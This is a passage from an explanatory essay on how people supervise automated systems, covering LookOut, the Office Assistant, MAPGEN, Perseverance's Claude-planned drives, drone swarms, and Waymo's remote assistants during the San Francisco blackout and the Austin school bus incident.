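LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change, or they could set the two thresholds directly. Setting the thresholds is more realistic, since few people could say whether a missed offer of help has a utility of 0.4 or 0.2. The exact number often matters little. In the first example, changing that utility from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers p* only from 60% to 53%.

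A bigger problem with default settings is that the company choosing them may not share the user's interests. A company that wants people to try a new feature has a reason to underestimate how much unwanted offers annoy them. Utilities can also change as people come to rely on the software. Someone who has stopped reading emails carefully because LookOut usually catches the meetings will lose more when it misses one, which is the same kind of omission error as in the cockpit experiments.

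The probabilities can also be wrong. Half of LookOut's training messages were relevant to the calendar, but the share in a real inbox may be far lower. If it is 10%, then when LookOut calculates an 80% probability that a message is relevant, the true probability is only about 31%, because relevant messages are rarer to begin with. With the thresholds above, LookOut would open the calendar when it should have done nothing. It kept learning from each user's own email, which could correct the error over time.

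LookOut provides little evidence of how well this approach works. Horvitz reported data on when people wanted help but no experiment comparing users with and without the program, and Microsoft never released LookOut as a product. Mutlu finds the same pattern of acting, asking or waiting in later products. Google Maps, for example, changes the route by itself when a road closes, asks before switching to a slightly faster route, and otherwise only displays the traffic.

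### Badly timed help and the cost of interruption

Microsoft's Office Assistant is the best-known example of unwelcome help. It arrived in Office 97, usually as an animated paperclip, and offered to help with a letter when someone typed a greeting such as "Dear". It grew partly out of Lumiere, an earlier project in which Horvitz and colleagues used people's actions and words to estimate what they were trying to do. But the product used simple rules to decide when the character should appear and kept no lasting profile of the user's skill. Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001.

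The paperclip often correctly detected that the user was writing a letter. But an experienced writer gains almost nothing from help with a letter, so the benefit in Horvitz's formula is close to zero and p* is close to 1. The relevant goal is getting help, and a program can identify the task perfectly without knowing whether the user wants help.

LookOut could delay an offer of help as well as withhold it, because even wanted help can come too early. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they called up the calendar. They waited longer with longer messages, presumably because they wanted to finish reading, but the delay levelled off beyond a certain length. LookOut used this pattern to time its offers, and could learn a separate pattern for each user.

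Brian Bailey and Joseph Konstan measured the effects of badly timed interruptions in *On the Need for Attention-Aware Systems* (2006). They gave people a main task and interrupted them with a smaller one, either in the middle of the main task or between two tasks. People interrupted in the middle took 3% to 27% longer, made twice as many errors and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. The interruptions were the same in both cases, so a program could avoid much of the harm by waiting briefly for a break between tasks.

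That remedy works only if the matter can wait, as a meeting next Thursday can wait until the user has finished a paragraph. Jiang and Arkin distinguish robots that react immediately to a trigger from robots that first reason about costs and benefits, and they note that a critical emergency may leave no time for reasoning.

### Can users predict the machine?

Horvitz's method lets software adapt to the user's attention, but makes it less predictable. Under the thresholds above, LookOut might open the calendar for an email in the morning but only ask a question about the same email in the afternoon, because the user was concentrating harder. LookOut also learns, so it might stop reacting to a kind of message that it used to catch. Shneiderman's objection applies here, because a user who can't tell when LookOut will act can't safely rely on it to detect meetings.

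In manual mode, LookOut could put a red tick on its icon whenever it would have acted, and the user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. A cautious user could watch these predictions for a few weeks before letting the program act by itself. Clicking the icon always started the service, so users also had a predictable way to get help.

Ordinary software isn't always perfectly predictable either. Many people who insert a picture into a Word document can't say where it will end up. They put up with this because they can see the result at once and undo it. They can also see and close a calendar that an assistant opens by mistake, but they may not be able to undo an email it sends or a payment it makes.

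### Language-model assistants

Like LookOut, a language model that receives a vague request can answer on a guess, ask what the user means, or wait for more information. Models often answered too soon in experiments by Philippe Laban, Hiroaki Hayashi and colleagues, described in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). The researchers split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or summarising documents into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one at a time. The average performance of 15 models was 39% lower than when they received the full instructions at once.

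Dividing the instruction into pieces caused little of the loss. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they did about 95% as well as with the original instruction. In the longer conversations, they often filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a full answer early and kept relying on it even after the user supplied more information. An early guess did more harm than a wrong calendar page would, because it also affected later answers. The users were simulated, though, and a real person might notice a false assumption and correct it.

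One reason for such guesses is that developers often train models to produce the best next reply, and a question rarely looks as helpful as an answer. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Shirley Wu, Michel Galley and colleagues instead simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewarded the model for replies that eventually led to a good result. In a test with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, their model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%. In Horvitz's terms, the simulations estimate the utility of asking from its later effects, so nobody has to set it by hand.

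Offering help unprompted is harder to get right. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 people program with three versions of an assistant. One replied only when asked, and the other two also started conversations based on what the programmer was doing. Programmers worked more efficiently with the two that took the initiative, but the interruptions disrupted their work. The assistant was less disruptive when it showed where it was working in the code and what it was doing. The study is too small to establish how often an assistant should start a conversation, but it supports Shneiderman's view that people cope better with software whose activity they can see.

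## Mars rover planning: people and software build a plan together

For years, NASA staff used a mixed-initiative program called MAPGEN every day to plan the work of Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004. MAPGEN joined an existing plan editor to newer software that reasons about constraints, as Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues describe. Unlike LookOut, MAPGEN did not have to estimate whether its users wanted help, because they asked for it. It took the initiative more narrowly, by adjusting the other activities whenever someone moved one, so that the plan stayed within the rules.

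### One plan a day

A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes to reach Mars at its average distance, far longer than the delay to the Moon that gave rise to supervisory control. Because nobody can steer a rover with that delay, the mission sent each rover a plan for every sol, or Martian day, which lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. Staff wanted the latest data before they started planning, which left them 19.5 hours to prepare the next sol's commands.

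Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, explain that scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could make. They had only rough estimates of the available time and energy when they chose, and too few requests would have left some of both unused. So every session involved leaving things out. It went roughly like this:

1. Scientists studied the data from the previous sol and made their requests, each with a priority. They also set constraints for the day, for example that measurements of atmospheric haze must be at least 30 minutes apart.
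2. Staff added engineering tasks, such as testing a heater. Requests that were not yet in the plan waited in a list called the hopper.
3. The Tactical Activity Planner, the person in charge of the plan, picked a few requests and told MAPGEN to fit them in. The software found times for them and added any supporting activities they needed.
4. The planner moved activities to better times, and MAPGEN shifted others to restore consistency. The planner repeated these two steps until the sol was full.
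5. At an approval meeting, scientists and mission specialists criticised the plan, and the planner had to explain and defend it.
6. Engineers turned the approved plan into detailed commands, checked them and sent them to the rover.

If MAPGEN spent too long trying to place a request, given the request's priority, it left the request out and moved on. This gave the planner an answer quickly, but MAPGEN could miss the best plan because it did not search every possible one.

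### Constraint propagation

To see how the software kept a plan consistent, suppose a rover is awake from 10:00 to 14:00, can draw at most 100 watts and has three things to do.

| Activity | Length | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Panorama | 60 minutes | 50 W |
| Spectrometer reading | 90 minutes | 60 W |
| Radio link to an orbiter, fixed at 13:00 | 30 minutes | 70 W |

Any two of these together would exceed 100 watts, so they have to run one at a time. Only half an hour remains after the radio link, so the panorama and the reading must both finish by 13:00. The power limit does not determine which goes first. The software picks an order, say the panorama first, and works out what follows:

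latest start of the reading: 13:00 − 90 minutes = 11:30

latest start of the panorama: 11:30 − 60 minutes = 10:30

earliest start of the reading: 10:00 + 60 minutes = 11:00

Passing limits from one activity to the next is called constraint propagation. It gives each activity a range of start times, here 10:00 to 10:30 for the panorama and 11:00 to 11:30 for the reading. If the planner drags the panorama from 10:00 to 10:20, the software moves the reading from 11:00 to 11:20. It stops the planner from dragging the panorama past 10:30, because the reading would overlap with the radio link.

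The planner may want the reading first. An ordinary move cannot put it there, so MAPGEN had a "super-move" that temporarily dropped the orderings the software itself had chosen. If a scientist now asks for another 45 minutes of imaging that also cannot overlap with anything, no arrangement will work, because the day has only two spare half-hours. Something must then be dropped, with the priorities as a guide.

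Real energy use is harder to handle than this because it depends on everything the rover does. The old plan editor calculated energy use by simulating the whole plan, and could flag a problem but not fix it.

### Why planners rarely used "plan all"

MAPGEN could also build the entire plan with one command, "plan all". This produced plans with close to the largest possible number of observations, but planners rarely used it. The plans had no intuitive structure, which made them hard to defend at the approval meeting, and early tests had already shown that people could not analyse a complete automatic plan in the time they had.

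Planners preferred to add a few requests at a time, or to place one activity near a time they had chosen. The final plan was much the same, but they had followed how it was built and had a version ready to send at almost any point. This fits Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who watched a program make every choice understood the situation less well. Colleagues were also about to question the rover planners on the plan, which gave them a reason to understand it that most supervisors lack.

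For the same reason, a small edit had to leave most of the plan unchanged. Many timetables usually satisfied the constraints, and MAPGEN showed the one closest to the planner's current timetable. If adding one photograph had rearranged the whole sol, the planner would have had to check everything again. The software might also have undone adjustments that the planner had made for reasons not recorded in the software.

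Some of those reasons were missing only because MAPGEN accepted nothing but hard limits. A scientist could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not add that close to noon was best. Bresina and colleagues were already working on a way to include such preferences. They thought it infeasible to write down everything else that made a plan good, such as which combination of cuts would be least painful or how complicated it would be to turn the plan into commands. The TRAINS-95 user who accepted one delay and avoided another also had preferences like these.

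SpaceNews quoted MAPGEN's developers as saying that mission staff estimated the program had increased the rovers' scientific return by 20% to 40%. The estimate is plausible, but nobody planned a rover's activities by hand for comparison. The staff's continued use of MAPGEN is better evidence that it was useful. Bresina (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations*, reported that it was still in service after more than two years and had influenced the planning system for NASA's next rover mission.

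MAPGEN's clearest shortcoming was how poorly it explained conflicts. When an activity would not fit, it could list the conflicting constraints, but there could be hundreds. During planning, only the developers used these lists, to find bugs. Bresina and colleagues found ways to cut the lists to about a tenth of their length, but a hurried planner would still have had dozens of constraints to read.

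Language models may explain plans better. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers scientists' questions about routes produced by a separate planning program, and can rerun that program to compare alternatives. In tests, 90.9% of its answers were faithful to the program's output, but a scientist who needs the explanation would have difficulty noticing which answers were not.

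### Perseverance schedules its own day

The Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, now does some of this work on Mars. Until October 2023, staff on Earth fixed the time of every activity. They could not predict exactly how long a task would take or how cold the rover would be, so they left generous margins, and the rover often sat awake and idle, draining its battery. Software called Onboard Planner lets it start the next activity early, turn its heaters on later on a warm day or sleep longer. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that idle time fell significantly. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that scientific productivity rose by more than 10%.

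Some of the gain comes from optional activities, which run only if the rover has spare energy. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, found that 96% of them succeeded over about 300 sols, adding about 7.7% to the regular activities. By September 2025 the software had carried out 384 plans, and no fault had forced the team to return to the old method.

MAPGEN's planners approved a timetable, but Perseverance's staff now approve a set of activities and limits that could produce many timetables, and learn afterwards which one the rover followed. Because the rover revises its schedule at least hourly while awake, engineers could not test every possible outcome. They tested individual functions, then replayed plans from earlier in the mission. They left out a feature that would have made rescheduling more efficient, because the gain did not justify verifying the extra code. Development began in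 2016, and the software entered service seven years later, after more than 150 staff had taken a training course.

Perseverance also does much of its own steering. Human route planners send waypoints and mark areas to avoid, and the rover finds its way around obstacles it sees. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had covered about 75% of its distance in this mode by December 2025. The paper also gives a figure of over 90% for autonomous driving, presumably counted differently. In October 2026, Perseverance passed Opportunity's record for distance driven on another world, with just over 45 kilometres (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven*, 2026).

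The planners' judgement is not always better than the rover's. In autumn 2024 they chose a slope that looked easy, much like ground rovers had crossed before, but it was so loose that drive after drive stopped early. The team got the rover up by moving to a rockier side of the hill and sometimes driving it backwards.

A few weeks later, the rover reached ground so featureless that it could not measure its movement by comparing camera images, and two drives stopped. For the next drive, planners switched off the usual safeguard and had the rover confirm its progress only once every 20 metres. Unlike the driver of a car, they had time to check the design before overriding a safeguard, and they knew from it that the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for that distance without moving forward.

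### Two drives planned by Claude

In December 2025, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) let an AI model choose the waypoints as well. They gave Anthropic's Claude images from orbit, data on the ground's slope and material from years of driving the rover. The model identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples and laid out a route in ten-metre segments. It then revised the route several times and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later.

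Before sending the plan, engineers ran its commands through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. For example, they divided the route more finely than Claude had at a narrow corridor between sand ripples, because ground-level photographs showed the ripples more clearly.

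Claude had not seen those photographs, so the correction shows that reviewers are useful when they have information the model lacks, not that people read terrain better than the model does. Giving Claude the photographs might make that correction unnecessary, and reviewers would then have to find mistakes in a route planned with all the information they have.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. Two successful drives are too few to show how often Claude would choose a dangerous route, and neither organisation reported comparing its routes with ones people had drawn for the same ground. The simulation is a stronger safeguard than Claude's review of its own work, but it depends on what engineers know about the surface. It might well have approved a route over the loose slope that the human planners misjudged.

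### Why it works, and what it costs

Supervision seems to work better for Mars rovers than it did in Tempe or over the Atlantic, probably mainly because people do most of it before the machine acts. They have hours to find mistakes, and they can simulate the plan and ask specialists about anything they don't understand. This work doesn't require anyone to watch a screen for a rare signal. A programmer who reads a coding agent's plan before letting it run gets some of the same benefit.

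The rover's surroundings also help, because rocks don't move and a rover that stops when something looks wrong usually loses only time. One exception was Spirit, which drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

These conditions require many people and a lot of time. The team that operates Perseverance's wheels, arm and sampling equipment has included up to 60 engineers, so its fan-out is a small fraction of one machine per person. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier study of Mars operations that identified drafting and checking routes by hand as a main limit on what a mission can accomplish. The rover also needed more than five and a half years to cover its record distance, which Uber's test car, at 45 mph, would have covered in under 40 minutes.

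Automation could reduce the work of planning but also weaken people's understanding of the plan. MAPGEN's planners understood their plans because they built them piece by piece, and they avoided the command that produced a finished plan for them to review. The engineers who used Claude reviewed a finished route. A route may be easier to review than an activity plan, because a driver can trace it on a map, while an activity plan has hundreds of dependencies that are hard to see. But today's reviewers learned to judge routes by drawing them, and their successors may draw very few. JPL could test whether reviewers are getting worse by occasionally putting a dangerous waypoint in a simulated route and recording who catches it.

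## Waymo's remote assistants: one person for many vehicles

NASA can assign dozens of people to one rover because it has so few rovers, but a robotaxi company needs one person to oversee many cars. If each driverless car needed its own person, the company would still need as many people as if the cars had drivers. Its business therefore depends on fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise effectively. Researchers first studied fan-out with robots and drones.

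### How to calculate fan-out

The simplest model uses two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine runs well with nobody attending to it, and interaction time (IT) is how long one intervention takes. Suppose a robot runs for 60 seconds before it needs a new instruction, and the operator takes 10 seconds to give one. While that robot runs, the operator has time to instruct six others, so

fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 60 / 10 + 1 = 7.

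This assumes that the robots need help one after another, in perfect rotation, and that the operator switches between them instantly. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell argued in 2008 that a realistic formula must include waiting time (WT). A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one, because the operator has to work out what it was doing, or because nobody has noticed that it needs help. With 10 seconds of waiting in each intervention,

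fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 60 / (10 + 10) + 1 = 4.

In their drone simulation, the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of drones one person can control, by up to 67%. Operators' loss of situation awareness caused most of the delay. The same calculation applies to a programmer who runs several coding agents at once.

### Four drones and too little to do

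The formula gives a maximum, and an operator working far below it may get bored. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had people supervise simulated drones for four hours. The software needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and the participants were distracted for almost half the session.

Each person in the simulation supervised four drones, telling them where to search and labelling the targets they found as hostile or friendly. These tasks required 5% of the person's time, according to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, although most people kept themselves busy in the simulation for 11% of the time. At 5% for four drones, the simple formula would allow one person to supervise about 80.

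The best performer concentrated for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of it but scored only 1% lower, because he checked the drones often enough to help when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time. Cummings suggested that a little distraction may keep operators alert, but the evidence is weak because the experiment didn't assign people to be distracted, and the top scorer was also the most attentive. The experiment does show that a person can supervise well without watching constantly if events can wait until they next look, but someone supervising from the driver's seat often has to respond sooner.

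### A hundred robots and one commander

In November 2021, at a US Army training site, one person at a time commanded a swarm of more than a hundred drones and ground robots as it searched a mock town. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was paying several teams to develop such swarms. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concluded that a single human can.

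The commander could not see the town directly and used a virtual-reality headset that showed it as a model on a table. Wearable sensors recorded signs of strain such as changes in heart rate, which a program used to estimate the commander's workload every five seconds. The program classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams said in an Oregon State University interview, *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, that high workload typically lasted three to five minutes, often in stressful conditions such as a day with 29 mph winds.

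Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system and spent several hours a week using its interface, so a newly trained operator might do much worse. The workload program was also trained on a different task, and it used a model to estimate visual workload instead of measuring it. Even an accurate workload estimate would not show how many problems the commander failed to notice.

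The "one person" count also leaves out the staff who changed the drones' batteries during missions and the person who walked through the launch area with a device that revived drones the exercise had put out of action. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team's whole fleet had 183 vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another team in the programme divided the human work among five roles. That team's commander planned the mission, and a separate operator directed the swarm.

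### Delegation by named plays

Adams's commanders coped with so many robots partly because they rarely instructed them one by one. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman had proposed a way to avoid this, based on American football. A team names and practises its plays in advance, so the quarterback only has to call a name and perhaps change a detail. In their scheme, a supervisor calls a named play, adds as much detail as the situation needs, and leaves the rest to the software.

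In the swarm, a commander could point to a building and call the play "Surveil". The software chose nearby drones with suitable cameras, and they planned their own routes. The commander could also pick particular drones, which gave more control but took longer. Before the mission, the team combined many plays into a plan that the commander could start in stages. Adams said workload rose while a commander was adjusting a play and dropped once the play began, and that launching the prepared plan hardly affected it. Drones arranged their own replacements when their batteries ran low, so the commander did not have to deal with each one every 20 minutes.

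If a command takes 40 seconds to give and keeps a drone busy for ten minutes, an operator who instructs drones individually has a fan-out of 600 / 40 + 1 = 16. If each command goes to a group of ten, the operator can manage 16 groups, or 160 drones. This works only as long as the drones don't need individual help, and a mistaken command misdirects ten drones instead of one. A supervisor who specifies less of a play also has less work but can't predict the result as well, the same trade-off that worried Shneiderman about software agents.

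### How Waymo's cars ask for help

Robotaxis can't share plays so easily, because they carry different passengers to different places. Waymo limits the human work by letting the car decide when to involve a person. Its assistants don't continuously monitor any car, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), described how the arrangement works:

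1. The car meets an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a request. It may do this even when it could proceed alone.
2. Software passes the request to a free assistant with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The car remains in control and usually resolves the matter before anyone answers.
4. If it still needs advice, the assistant answers the question or suggests a path, typically within seconds.
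5. The car follows the advice or refuses it, and the assistant becomes available to other cars.

The simplest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean. A more senior team in the US deals with collisions, police and towing. The team can also prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had not done this outside training.

In McNamara's example of a refusal, an assistant suggested a path around an obstacle, but the car detected a cyclist about to cross that path and waited.

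This design avoids much of the vigilance problem, because assistants respond to requests instead of watching for a rare signal. But like the captain of flight 447, they join each situation without having seen it develop, and they have seconds to understand it. They also can't correct a mistake that the car doesn't detect. Uber's software in Tempe predicted that the road would be clear, so in a car with the same fault, nothing would have triggered a request for help.

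### Forty-three cars for each assistant

On 17 February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or 43 cars each. Waymo doesn't disclose how often the cars ask, but the staffing sets an upper limit. If a request takes 30 seconds, an assistant who never pauses needs

43 × 30 seconds = 1,290 seconds ≈ 21 minutes

to help every car once. Each car can therefore ask at most once in about 21 minutes on average.

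Some cars are off the road at any given time for charging, cleaning or repairs. If 2,000 are out, there are about 29 for each assistant, and each car can request help about once every 14 minutes. But assistants can't answer requests constantly, and the 70 include the team that handles collisions. If assistants spend half their time answering requests, the interval rises to about 29 minutes.

Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars provide about 400,000 rides in that time, or about 34 for each hour of assistants' work. An assistant can answer at most 120 half-minute requests in an hour, so the assistants have time for at most about 3.5 requests per ride. That rules out a person secretly driving every car, but the figures don't show whether a typical car requests help three times on every ride or once a week.

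### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. But the cars sometimes sent a request for an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, a precaution dating from the early days of the service. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, and sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed.

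An example with some invented numbers shows how this can happen to a service that seems well staffed. At 30 seconds per request, 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute. Suppose the fleet sends an average of 100 a minute. If the cars ask independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 100, or 10. The fleet would then send more than 140 requests in a minute less than once a week on average, and the assistants would quickly catch up.

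Now suppose a power cut adds another 100 requests a minute. The assistants fall behind by 60 every minute.

| Minutes after the power cut | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 600 | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 1,200 | 9 minutes |

If the extra requests stop after 20 minutes, the assistants can reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so they need another half-hour to clear it.

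The square-root rule fails here because the cars all have the same problem at the same time. Independent requests are easier to staff for in a bigger fleet, since they vary less in proportion to the total, but a shared problem causes a larger surge in requests.

The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because a car that is already waiting doesn't send more requests. However, a stationary car can block others, which may then need help too. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, his comment on the blackout, that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require freeing one particular car first, which is difficult if the software handles every request separately. Smith suspected that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests had made the delays worse.

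More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. Waymo suspended the service and later apologised at a city hearing.

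Waymo's main fix was to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections without asking for help as often. It also gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a way to prioritize problems. Reducing requests makes more sense than hiring for the worst day, because in the invented example Waymo would need 30 more assistants on duty at all times just to keep up during a power cut.

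In Horvitz's terms, the cars' threshold for sending requests to assistants was too low for the conditions. A request causes little delay when an assistant is free, but during a surge it can leave a car standing in traffic for several minutes, so the cars should send fewer requests as the queue grows.

Information about power cuts won't help with every shared problem. An earthquake, a flood or a software fault could also make many cars request help at once, so it matters what a car does when nobody answers. According to Smith, a system that simply pauses in a traffic lane while it waits for help arguably belongs at SAE Level 3, although Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4.

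### The school bus in Austin

Three weeks later, a Waymo car got a prompt but wrong answer. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident.

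The Waymo car, which had no passengers, was coming the other way and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent an assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth vehicle went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

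The car had correctly stopped for the bus, but the assistant's answer led it to pass. In the earlier model of a supervisor who corrects a machine, this is a correct output that the supervisor changes to a wrong one. Five human drivers made the same mistake that morning.

The car's ability to reject advice did not prevent the mistake. That ability helps when the car has better information than the assistant, as it did when it detected the cyclist. But this car requested help because its reading of the signals was uncertain, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. A safer rule would be for the car to stay stopped unless both its software and the assistant determine that the signals are off. The car would sometimes hold up traffic behind a parked bus unnecessarily, but that does far less harm than hitting a child.

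The NTSB has not explained why the assistant answered "No". Possible reasons include a poor view of the bus, a misread question and haste. McNamara wrote that Waymo judges assistants by how quickly and correctly they handle requests, which could encourage haste, but nothing published so far connects this to the mistake.

Assistants are probably not the main cause of Waymo's trouble with school buses. After Austin's school district reported several incidents, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to correct their software. The defect could make a car slow or stop for a school bus and then pass it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the software update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied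 that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion, and the reports don't indicate how often an assistant was involved.

### Senator Markey's findings

McNamara's letter was one of seven that Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, received after asking companies about their remote assistants in February 2026. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* compares the answers. Its main findings were that

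- all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants help their vehicles;
- only Waymo used assistants overseas, with about half of them in the Philippines;
- only Waymo had a large share of assistants without a US driving licence;
- network delays differed widely, and no federal standard sets a limit;
- every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin incident called into question.

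The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's staff.

| Company | Where assistants work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | One-way network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; at worst 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | US | No | 200 ms |
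| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Only to prompt a short move at 2 mph | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | US | No | At worst 333 ms |

Markey's concern about delay applies more to Tesla than to Waymo. A person who steers a car remotely acts on a delayed picture, as Sheridan's operators did with a lunar arm, and Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. An assistant who only gives advice takes seconds to answer, so the extra tenth of a second of delay from the Philippines makes little difference. During the blackout, cars waited because no assistant was free, so a faster network would not have helped.

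The finding about licences is more reasonable, because traffic rules differ between countries. Waymo replied that its assistants in the Philippines hold local licences and learn US road rules, and that it retrains all assistants every six months. The Austin incident is poor evidence against overseas staff, though. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US licence and whether a slow connection had played a part, but the assistant was in Michigan and the bus was standing still.

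His strongest complaint is about secrecy. The companies treat the rate of requests as a trade secret, and McNamara added that the raw number means little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a good reason to publish both the number of requests and the number of answers that changed what the car did. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether 43 cars per assistant is cautious or reckless. Motional, a robotaxi developer, did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its cars now handle such obstacles better, but it doesn't show that they send requests less often overall.

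The companies also differ in how they manage fatigue. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's shifts last about nine hours, and assistants can log out for a break when tired. Mackworth's results don't apply directly to people who answer a stream of questions, and none of the companies offered evidence that its schedule keeps answers accurate.

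Aurora gave the clearest account of what happens when nobody responds. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) wrote that a truck must remain safe without an answer, for example by pulling off the freeway. Waymo also designed its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants, but in San Francisco, cars waiting for answers sat in traffic lanes.

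### Rules and staffing in late 2026

Markey asked NHTSA to investigate how the industry uses remote assistants and said he was working on a bill to regulate it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. In July 2026 Kevin Mullin, a congressman from California, introduced a separate bill that would create standard procedures for driverless cars that encounter emergency crews. *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the bill as a response to incidents involving Waymo.

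The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant may have risen or fallen since February. Waymo was then operating in six US cities, but by August it was deploying cars to 15, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). McNamara expected the cars to need less help per mile as the software improved, which would let Waymo add cars faster than assistants. Bot Auto, which develops driverless trucks, announced in August that it would use assistants based in the US, as Guthrie (2026) reported in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, but it made no promise about their numbers.

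A bill in Washington, DC, goes furthest on staffing. A November version would let the city's taxi regulator set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, limit operators' hours and require them to hold a driving licence, according to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026).

A fixed ratio of assistants to cars would be easy to check but crude, because workload also depends on how often the cars need help. One assistant is plenty for 43 cars if each sends one request a day, but far too few if each sends one every ten minutes. No ratio that companies could afford would cover a surge like the one in San Francisco. Regulators could instead limit how long a car may block traffic while waiting for an answer, and require companies to test whether they can meet that limit by simulating a citywide power cut.

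## Coding agents: programmers who approve, monitor and interrupt

In some ways, a programmer who supervises a coding agent has an easier job than a Waymo assistant. The programmer chose the task, usually knows the project, and can leave the agent waiting for an hour without blocking a street. Many mistakes are easy to undo because programmers keep earlier versions of their code. But an agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, and a few mistakes, such as deleting a company's customer records, can be permanent.

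### How people and agents divide the work

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why a website logs people out when they change their password. The agent reads the relevant files, proposes a plan, edits the code and runs tests. If a test fails, the agent tries something else. As it works, it runs commands, typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder's contents to erasing the folder.

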